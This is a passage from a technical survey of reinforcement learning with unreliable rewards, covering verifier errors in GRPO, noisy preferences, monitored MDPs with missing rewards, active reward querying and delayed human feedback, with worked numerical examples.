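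Chen and colleagues report that when errors were of the kind their method models, it performed best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best alternative. When errors were continuous and satisfied the stricter assumptions of earlier methods, it performed about as well as those methods. The network can learn different error rates for different situations, unlike a single confusion matrix. But it can't detect that the sunlit cell's reading is wrong, because it receives only the readings.

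### Correcting verifier errors in GRPO

Verifiers for mathematics and code make both kinds of error. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers that look convincing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The share of correct answers that the checker rejects is a different figure. For example, a checker that accepts 50 correct answers and rejects 50 other answers, 19 of them correct, has rejected 19 of 69 correct answers, or 28%.

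Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verifier's mark with the surrogate reward defined above, so at the same error rates a 1 becomes 1.5 and a 0 becomes −0.17. This would have no effect in standard GRPO, because standardising within the group cancels any shift or rescaling.

Cai and colleagues note this and omit the standardisation. They subtract the mean reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a scale that is fixed or changes slowly. If the verifier accepts two responses in a group of eight and the scale is 1, the accepted responses get 1.43 and the rejected ones −0.48. Without the correction, they get 0.86 and −0.29. The correction multiplies both values by 1/0.6, so even without standardisation it only makes the updates larger and never changes which responses within a group training favours. The larger updates can matter when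 the reward is weighed against a KL penalty.

The forward correction needs only the probability ρ₁ that the verifier rejects a correct answer. It gives an accepted response a weight of ρ₁ and a rejected one a weight of ρ₁ − 1, and uses these weights in place of the advantages. With ρ₁ = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong answers, the averages are

- correct response: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0
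- wrong response: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

On average, training acts directly only on wrong responses, lowering their probability. Since the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, the correct ones gain what the wrong ones lose.

The forward weights equal the verifier's mark minus the constant 1 − ρ₁. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, ignoring clipping and other practical details. In practice, standard GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which the verifier rejects every response, while the forward correction makes all those responses less likely.

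### How well the verifier corrections work

To estimate ρ₁, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose a checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and TinyV overturns 3 of the 10 rejections in the sample. That suggests about 12 of the 40 rejections were wrong, so ρ₁ is roughly 12/(60 + 12), or 17%. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

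| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Checker with appeals | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

The forward correction scored highest with all four models, beating the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It is less clear that correcting errors caused the gain. Changing the rewards of answers that TinyV accepted made three of the four models worse, although TinyV may have accepted some wrong answers. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's standardisation, and dropping it could have helped by itself. A run without standardisation on uncorrected rewards would separate the two effects.

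Cai and colleagues' tests with wrong error rates fit this doubt. The forward correction's accuracy barely changed when ρ₁ was set too high or too low, as expected if the exact constant matters little. The backward correction still worked when the rates were too low, but did worse when they were too high, which makes the denominator smaller and the rewards larger.

Another experiment made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Standard GRPO reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is the strongest result for the corrections, but a constant shift and rescaling can't explain a 14-point difference. The change in how the algorithm computes advantages is a more likely cause.

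### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier errors merely slow GRPO down or change where it ends up. Their answer depends on a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

With the error rates used above, J = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A correct response earns J more reward on average than a wrong one, so dividing by the standard deviation σ of the observed rewards gives an advantage gap of J/σ. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, the verifier accepts 40% of all responses, so σ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.22. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2, so learning is about 40% slower at this success rate.

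For a simplified model with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, they derive the rate at which the probability p of a wrong response changes:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. The other factors are never negative, so p falls towards 0 if J is positive and rises towards 1 if J is negative. If J is 0, training has no consistent direction. The formula also shows that a model learns nothing about a prompt it always gets wrong, however good the verifier is.

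To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They ran the unit tests and flipped the results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives the average of five runs after 1,410 updates.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Problems solved |
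|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Training with a verifier slightly worse than chance (J = 0) destroyed the model's ability to solve these problems, while a verifier only moderately better than chance still improved it. At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections, and this difference becomes important when success is rare.

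These results support the claim about direction better than the claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 updates, and Rad and colleagues say the runs were too short to settle the question. The claim about final accuracy also depends on there being no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, training stops where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. Errors weaken the push from the reward, so they lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

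In the worst format that Cai and colleagues tested, the verifier still accepted 55% of correct answers and only 20% of wrong ones, yet training with standard GRPO reduced accuracy. The simplified model doesn't predict this, so a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement in practice.

### Wrong labels that repeat

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their main experiments the verifier works properly but compares answers with incorrect reference answers. They took these from the base model's own mistakes and removed any that turned out to be correct. With half of the reference answers wrong, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with standard GRPO and five variants:

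- Dr. GRPO, which changes the normalisation of the loss
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them
- DAPO, which skips groups with uniform rewards and raises the upper clipping limit
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to the advantage
- the forward correction, with the true error rate supplied

No variant beat standard GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once. All five variants scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO trained on correct answers.

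The main reason for the disagreement is that these errors repeat. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15 but the reference says 12. The model answers 15 half the time, 12 20% of the time, and something else otherwise. The verifier accepts none of the correct responses and 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4 for this question, and training pushes the model towards 12. For a question with a correct reference, J is 1. If half of the references are wrong in this way, the average J is 0.3, but GRPO only compares responses to the same question, so the model learns the right answers to half of the questions and wrong answers to the rest.

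With random flips, as in the experiment of Rad and colleagues, a correct solution that went unrewarded once could be rewarded the next time, so sampling more responses averaged out the errors. When the reference answer is wrong, sampling more only repeats the mistake. A constant correction can't help either, because it treats both halves of the questions alike, so somebody has to find out which references are wrong.

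Errors caused by formatting fall in between. They also repeat, but unlike with a wrong reference, the model can still earn the reward by giving the correct answer in a format that the checker accepts. This may be partly why training with the rule-based checker improved all four models that Cai and colleagues tested.

Zhu and Kang also found that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With only wrong references, the model earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct ones, because it already tended to make the mistakes in the wrong references. A rising training reward therefore did not show that the model was improving.

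Zhu and Kang obtained similar results with human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction gave no consistent improvement and did significantly worse than standard GRPO on one model. For data like these, checking labels is likely to help more than changing the algorithm.

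### Preference errors that depend on what people see

The same distinction applies to comparisons. Suppose people prefer the better of two clips 95% of the time, and random errors then flip 20% of their answers. The better clip now wins 77% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the clips shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, but the better clip still gets the higher reward. With enough comparisons, random flips below 50% mostly change the reward's scale.

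Real mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the fixed flip rate with a function of the two clips. In one version, the probability of an error is the smaller of 1 and 1/d², where d is the distance between the clips, so a pair at distance 2 gets the wrong label 25% of the time and a pair at distance 5 only 4% of the time. In another, errors depend on the difference in the forces the robot applies at its joints, because violent movements make a clip hard to judge. A third version flips the labels of the pairs whose predicted returns are closest.

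Mistakes in comparing two nearly equal clips do little harm, because either choice is nearly right. Systematic errors on clips with large forces are worse, because the reward model can learn them as if they were preferences. The policy would then be rewarded for using too much or too little force.

Li and colleagues tested methods on simulated walking, running and manipulation tasks with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong, focusing on RIME, a leading method for detecting and removing wrong labels. RIME's performance dropped significantly with some kinds of feature-dependent error, and methods without a filter outperformed it in most settings. A filter can detect a random flip because the flipped label differs from the labels on similar pairs. But when similar pairs share an error, the wrong labels are consistent with one another and the correct ones can look like errors.

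On the walking task, however, Li and colleagues found that RIME handled errors linked to joint forces more easily than random flips. When they used language models to judge the clips, the resulting errors resembled feature-dependent errors. A method's success on randomly flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that it will work with a human or AI judge.

### Random rewards and clipping

If a coin decides every reward, J is 0 and the rewards contain no information about the task. Some researchers have nevertheless reported that language models improve with random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) is the best-known example. According to Zhu and Kang, it reported gains of up to 24 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from training on incorrect answers, and attributed them to reasoning patterns the model had learned in pretraining. They also cite it, among other papers, for the claim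 that clipping helps a model learn from bad rewards.

Clipping can push a policy in a consistent direction even when rewards are random. Suppose a response's advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε is 0.2. While the probability ratio ρ of a token stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Outside that range, clipping removes the push that would move ρ further from 1 and leaves the one that moves it back, so on average the token's probability is pulled towards its old value.

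The effect of this pull depends on a token's old probability. A token at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the clip can only push it up. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so a small random increase is enough to trigger a downward push. Over many updates, this can favour what the model already tends to write.

The two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-low increases entropy and clip-high decreases entropy*). The upper limit reduces entropy by holding back unlikely tokens that are becoming more common, while the lower limit preserves it by slowing the disappearance of tokens that are becoming rarer.

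Lower entropy can raise a benchmark score without teaching the model anything. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, making it give its most common answer more often moves its accuracy on that question closer to 100%. The same change lowers accuracy on questions where its most common answer is wrong. So the gain depends on what the model could already do, which would explain why random rewards might help one family of models and not another.

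The bias also appears only when updates are fairly large. At the start of each batch the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect until later passes have moved the policy. Rad and colleagues calculate that, for small steps, clipping doesn't change the average direction of training to a first approximation. Their run with J = 0 tests the bias directly, because every solution had a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was correct. With clipping on, the model improved by only 0.6 points, compared with 8 points with a perfect verifier. This is evidence against a large effect in one Qwen model on Python problems, but it doesn't rule out a large effect in models trained specifically for mathematics.

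Zhu and Kang offer a simpler explanation for the gains from incorrect answers. They examined 20 randomly chosen reference answers from the supposedly incorrect data behind *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After their full procedure removed 16.4% of the data, training on the remaining answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any final answer in a box. Much of the apparent learning from wrong answers may therefore have been learning the expected format.

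This explanation covers incorrect reference answers but not coin-flip rewards, which have no reference answers to contaminate. Zhu and Kang tested random answers, such as an arbitrary whole number between 1 and 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Unlike a coin flip, though, a random reference stays the same for each question, and hardly any response matches it. When one of 16 responses matches by luck, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, so a few accidental matches can produce very large updates. A coin flip rewards about half of all responses, so it doesn't have this effect.

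Benchmark contamination could also contribute. If a model saw the benchmark problems during pretraining, any training that makes it more confident might bring out memorised answers. Zhu and Kang guarded against this by including two sets of competition problems published after their base model's last update. New claims about learning from unreliable rewards need the same precaution and two control runs, one with coin-flip rewards and one that rewards only the format.

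## Rewards that are missing at some steps

An owner who is out of the room gives no reward, unlike a faulty sensor, which still returns a number at every step. Recording the missing reward as 0, as in the earlier button example, treats the outcome as worth exactly 0. The reward's zero point is arbitrary, so that 0 can be better or worse than the real outcomes. If a reward model's outputs run from −5 to −1, 0 is better than all of them, and the agent learns to go where nobody is watching, whereas if they run from 1 to 5, 0 is worse and the agent learns to stay in view.

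### Entering zero, skipping and filling in

Suppose the robot drives straight from A to the charger, but the owner leaves the room just before it arrives, so only the last reward is missing. The software can record the missing reward as 0, skip the update, or use an estimate, say 0.9, from a reward model trained on arrivals the owner did see. The table uses γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and the earlier critic values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for A, B and C.

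| Treatment | DQN target for the last move | PPO return from A | PPO advantage of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, if seen | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Enter 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Skip | None | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Fill in 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Entering 0 for the missing reward makes PPO discourage a good first move. DQN can skip the transition without affecting the others. In PPO, the missing reward also affects earlier steps' returns, so the software has to cut the episode there and use the critic's value for the rest of the return, which gives 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.57. If the reward for moving from B to C were missing, the cut would come at B and A's return would lose the observed reward of 1 as well.

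In GRPO, a response without a score should be excluded from the group. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0, and the verifier times out on a fourth. Scoring the fourth as 0 gives it an advantage of −1, as if it were wrong. If it is excluded, the other three get advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41.

Skipping and filling in both assume that whether someone records a reward doesn't depend on its size. Suppose docking works half the time, and the owner records 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Among the recorded attempts, 80% are successes, so both methods give a value of about 0.8 instead of the true 0.5.

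### Monitored MDPs

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process, the monitor, which determines when the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For the cleaning robot, the environment's state is the robot's cell, and the monitor's state is whether the owner is at home. At each step the robot chooses both a move and a monitor action, such as calling the owner over, which might give a monitor reward of −0.2.

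The environment produces a reward rᴱ at every step, but the robot observes either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". It always observes the monitor's reward rᴹ, here −0.2 for a call and 0 otherwise. It must maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including every rᴱ it didn't observe. The definition also allows a monitor that distorts rewards, but the results below assume a truthful one, which shows either the true reward or ⊥.

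With this separation, the owner's absence changes what the robot observes but not what its actions are worth. Spilling water is still bad when the house is empty. Parisi and colleagues object to modeling the spill as a delayed penalty that arrives when the owner comes home, because the reward would then depend on the robot's history unless the state recorded everything relevant the robot had done.

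In a small environment, Q-learning with a reward model that predicts the missing rewards converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and can see each environment reward in at least one monitor state. If some rewards are never visible, several reward functions may fit everything the agent could observe. The task is unsolvable if no single policy is optimal for all of them.

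### Why an optimistic agent settles for the small coin

Even in a solvable task, the agent may never observe the rewards it needs to learn the best policy. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts in the second cell from the left. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can't learn this without pressing it first.

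A common way to explore is optimism, where the agent starts with high estimates for everything it hasn't tried and lowers them when rewards are lower than expected. Suppose the corridor has six cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. If the agent initially values both coins at 2, it estimates that going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.46, so it goes left. If it can observe the reward, its estimate for the small coin falls to 0.1 and it tries the right end next.

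If the agent hasn't pressed the button, it observes ⊥ and the estimate stays at 2. Suppose the button is in the starting cell, and pressing it takes one step and gives a reward of −0.2. Pressing it and then going left is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than 2. The agent therefore collects the small coin forever and gets a true return of 0.1 instead of 0.73. A reward model doesn't help, because it has no observed coins to learn from.

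More frequent rewards wouldn't help either. If every empty cell gave a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent would still take the small coin, since that ends the penalties sooner.

### Exploration that ignores the reward

Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from maximising reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, including the monitor's state and action. It takes the least-tried pair as its goal g and computes

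β = log t / N(g)

where t is the number of steps so far and N(g) is the number of times it has tried that pair. If β exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores after 10,000 steps if it has tried some pair fewer than ten times. After a million steps, the requirement has risen only to 14, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time.

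To find its way to the goal, the agent learns a separate function S for each pair, using the target

1[(s, a) = g] + γ max S(s′, a′)

where the first term is 1 if the agent has just tried the goal pair and 0 otherwise. This is DQN's target with a different reward, and the agent can always observe this one. Collecting a coin with the button pressed is one of the pairs, so the agent eventually tries it however unattractive the button looks.

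The experiments used tabular Q-learning in small grid worlds, with coins worth 1 and 0.1. Five monitors hid rewards in different ways. One hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. The other four required the agent to ask for a reward at a penalty of 0.2, switch monitoring on with a button, find an available expert, or complete a sequence of monitor actions. Only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in every setting. The comparison methods also filled in missing rewards with a learned model, but they settled on worse policies even when rewards were hidden at random.

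### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for its current action only if it pays a fixed price c. Unobserved rewards still count towards its return. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but evaluating each additional patient costs £5,000, so at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money.

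Ordinary Q-learning can't find that point. A query doesn't change what happens next in the environment, so every action is worth exactly c less with a query than without one. The algorithm learns this difference and stops querying, even if it hasn't yet learned which actions are good. Querying improves later decisions, but a Q-value for the current state doesn't include that benefit unless the state also records what the agent has learned.

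Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first consider an agent that chooses repeatedly between a few options. Their rule is to keep paying as long as

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite)

where m is the estimated number of observations needed to change which option looks best, and α is a setting. Suppose c = 2, m = 5, α = 1 and committing now would lose an expected 0.02 per round. The agent should keep paying with 1,000 rounds left, since 10 is less than 20, but not with 400 left, when the expected loss is only 8. A rule that considered just one more observation would stop too soon, because a single observation rarely changes the favourite. Once it is best to stop, it is never worth starting again, because the agent knows no more than before and has fewer rounds in which to use the information.

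In tasks with many states, the method estimates how much more the agent would earn per episode if it knew a particular reward. The agent should observe that reward a number of times equal to this value times the number of episodes left, divided by c, the penalty for each observation. If knowing the reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain and c is 10, the agent should observe it twice. A reward that the agent receives whatever it does has no information value, however large it is.

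This method did best in a test where most states were unavoidable, because it didn't observe the rewards in those states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward but made too many observations, and simpler rules did better overall. When the penalty for observing rewards was large, never observing them did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

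Schulze and Evans instead have the agent simulate possible futures before each action. A simulated query branches into the different rewards the agent might see, and the agent's beliefs are updated in each branch, so the estimated value of a query includes the better decisions that follow. With a standard version of the search, the agent queried far too rarely because the rough simulations didn't use the information gained from queries. After Schulze and Evans fixed this, the search was nearly optimal on small problems and beat Q-learning with specialised query rules on larger ones.

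These methods store beliefs about each state separately, which is impossible in large tasks. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a more scalable approach for problems such as molecular design, where each reward may require a long simulation or an experiment. A neural network estimates the reward instead, and active learning keeps the network accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. The paper reports that this makes training orders of magnitude faster.

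### Rewards that nobody can ever see

If a reward is permanently hidden, an agent cannot discover it by exploring more or by giving up other reward to see it. For these cases, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. In their example, one path leads to gold, one to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy takes the path to the gold, even if the third path actually leads to the treasure.

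The difficulty is that pessimism about unseen rewards also discourages the agent from looking for those it could see. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In most episodes, the agent maximises its return, with a bonus for uncertainty about rewards it has seen and the minimum reward for those it hasn't. In occasional others, it only tries to observe new rewards. If it has tried a state and action n times without seeing the reward, it assumes that the chance of seeing it could still be as high as

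1 − exp(−β/n)

With β = 3, this limit falls from 95% after one attempt to 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps in which the policy is noticeably worse than minimax-optimal. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times larger for a monitor that shows rewards 5% of the time than for one that always shows them. The algorithm beat the least-tried-pair method in 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it in the other five. Giving the algorithm a correct model of the monitor in advance reduced training by about 30% in one task.

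In a grid world, the pessimistic method learned to avoid cells whose rewards were permanently hidden, while the least-tried-pair method kept visiting them. This test favours pessimism because the hidden rewards were the worst possible, −10. The least-tried-pair method also started from random reward estimates, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic starting estimates would eventually have solved the problem.

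### Missing rewards with DQN

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tested the three simple treatments with DQN. A robot in a 10-by-10 grid gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. It can accept a penalty of 0.2 to see the reward for a step. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible states, far too many to store in a table.

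When a reward model filled in the missing rewards, the agent soon learned to water properly and stopped querying. When the software entered 0 for unseen rewards, the agent queried all the time. Watering a dry plant then seemed to be worth 0.8 with a query and 0 without, which explains why the agent queried while watering, but not why it also queried while moving. When updates were skipped instead, the agent queried only when it watered. The version with the reward model probably avoided Q-learning's problem with queries because DQN continued to act randomly at least 10% of the time, so it still queried occasionally regardless of its Q-values.

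In a second test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, this task is unsolvable, because the robot's observations can't rule out that watering is bad in the right half. The robot still watered plants about equally well in both halves. The reward model's input was a view centred on the robot that didn't include whether monitoring was on, so its inputs were much alike in the two halves.

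The same generalisation caused a failure when the right half contained cacti, which carried a 1-point penalty for watering. The robot had never seen this penalty, so it watered the cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though they looked different.

As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the worst of ten drawn at random. This cautious policy watered one unfamiliar kind of plant 0.75 times per episode, compared with 4.0 for a policy based on a single model, and it still watered familiar plants. Optimising for the average of all ten models reduced the figure to 1.2, so most of the improvement came from using several models rather than from assuming the worst. The 4.0 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0.

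In long runs, the agent in the first task collected less reward after about 6 million steps and started asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn, but they call the evidence preliminary.

They leave PPO for future work. The closest evidence for PPO comes from preference learning, where the true reward is missing at every step and a reward model predicts it. Lee and colleagues' PPO runs, described earlier, show that PPO can learn this way. But in those runs the researchers decided when to collect feedback, so the agent couldn't ask for it or avoid it.

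If PPO controlled the queries, it would have the same problem as Q-learning. When the policy queries half the time, with a penalty of 0.2 per query, querying has an advantage of −0.1 and not querying has an advantage of +0.1, so each update makes queries rarer whether or not the reward model is accurate. A simple precaution would be to request the reward at a fixed fraction of steps, chosen at random, instead of letting the policy decide.

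## Rewards that arrive late or only at the end

It can also be unclear which action earned a reward. An owner watching the cleaning robot needs a moment to react, so praise for one move may arrive after the next one, and the algorithm has to estimate which recent action earned it. A reward model for language models usually scores only the finished response, so a single score covers hundreds of tokens. Every token may have contributed to that score, and the algorithm has to estimate how much each one did.

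### Spreading feedback over recent actions

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, handled reaction time with a delay distribution, which gives the probability of each possible delay between an action and the feedback on it. Their method is a version of TAMER that predicts the trainer's feedback with a deep neural network H(s, a). When feedback f arrives, training reduces

w (H(s, a) − f)²

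for each recent action, where w is the probability that the feedback refers to that action. They assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. Suppose the robot makes one move per second and feedback arrives at second 10. The move made between seconds 7 and 8 gets a weight of 1/3.8 ≈ 0.26. The latest move gets 0.8/3.8 ≈ 0.21, because the distribution rules out delays below 0.2 seconds, and moves that ended before second 6 get 0.

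Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes on the Atari game *Bowling*. They gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so the algorithm stored each signal with the actions it might refer to and trained on them repeatedly. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15 minutes. Double DQN, which learned from the game score, found no useful policy in the same time.

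In a small comparison, agents did worse with a gamma delay distribution from earlier work on TAMER (mean delay about 0.6 seconds) than with the uniform distribution. Trainers tended to wait two to four seconds to see how many pins fell. The gamma distribution puts less than 1% of its weight on delays in that range, compared with 53% for the uniform distribution, so it credited the feedback almost entirely to what the agent did after the throw.

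Crediting feedback to the wrong action can teach the robot the opposite of what the trainer intends. Suppose feedback arrives immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The robot shuttles between B and C, and the trainer gives +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left. If the software credits each signal to the latest move, moving right averages 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2 and moving left +0.2. Spreading each signal equally over the last three moves shrinks these averages to −0.07 and +0.07, so moving right still scores lower. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which match the true delays, raise the average for moving right to +0.04. Varying the robot's moves helps much more. If the neighbouring moves are right or left at random, their feedback averages out, and equal spreading gives +0.33 for moving right and −0.33 for moving left.

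### Combining feedback with a Q-function

Deep TAMER learns only from the trainer, so it has nothing new to learn from once the trainer leaves. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined it with DQN for tasks that also have a reward from the environment. They train H on the feedback and Q on the environment's reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

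Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, reaching 0.37 after 10,000 steps. Suppose early in training Q's values in B are wrongly 0.4 for moving left and 0.3 for moving right, while H predicts −0.33 and +0.33. The sums are 0.07 and 0.63, so the robot moves right, towards the reward that will correct Q. Feedback never enters Q's targets, so praise can't create the positive reward cycles described earlier. Mistaken feedback also has less influence as α_h falls.

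In the experiments, a program acted as the trainer, with the delays used in the example above. The agents treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. Adding this feedback directly to DQN's reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, the agent did about as well as DQN without any feedback. Less frequent feedback hurt all the methods that used it, especially Deep TAMER. DQN-TAMER was the most robust. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving but DQN-TAMER continued to improve, both in the maze and in a taxi task that involved picking up and dropping off a passenger.

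These results show that the method tolerates a wrong delay distribution, at least when the true delays are short. They are weaker evidence about real trainers, because the feedback came from a program that measures distance and so lacked several traits of human feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the gains as slight and points out that human feedback tends to be too positive, to depend on the agent's policy and to change over time.

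### How a final score fades in PPO

Language-model training commonly sets γ = 1, so a score at the last token keeps its full value in the return. But PPO's advantage estimate is a weighted sum of TD errors, and the weight shrinks by a factor of λ for each token of delay. With λ = 0.95, a common default, the TD error at the last token of a 100-token response has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 in the first token's advantage. If the response scores 1 point more than the critic expected, that advantage rises by only 0.006. In a 1,000-token response, the weight is about 10⁻²².

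This does no harm if the critic is accurate. Suppose a mistake at token 30 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 20%. An accurate critic's prediction falls by 0.6 at that token, which gives the mistake a negative advantage even without the final score. If the critic misses the mistake, the final score comes too late to correct the advantage. GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token the same advantage, but it also penalises the 29 sound tokens before the mistake as much as the mistake itself.

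### Pretraining the critic and changing λ

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced PPO's failures on long chains of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) to two faults in the critic. One arises because developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses and tends to score unfinished ones lower. The critic's values therefore rise as the response gets longer, so each new token looks like an improvement.

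For instance, suppose the critic's value rises by 0.01 per token over 100 tokens and ends exactly at the true score. With λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of 0.20 and a token ten steps from the end gets 0.08, even though no token was better than any other. In the experiments, this bias favoured early tokens, and responses quickly became much shorter. The rewards probably did not cause this, because the checker that supplied them ignored length.

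The remedy is to pretrain the critic. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on their actual scores before starting PPO. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attributed the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

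The other fault develops during training. The critic's target is its current value plus the advantage estimate, so with λ = 0.95 the final score also has little weight in the targets for tokens far from the end, where the critic learns mostly from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, which makes the final score the target at every token. They kept a lower λ for the policy because policy updates are more sensitive to noise. They argue that a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy update. This is true of the value subtracted at the current token, but when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes the critic's values for later tokens, and errors in those values still bias the estimate.

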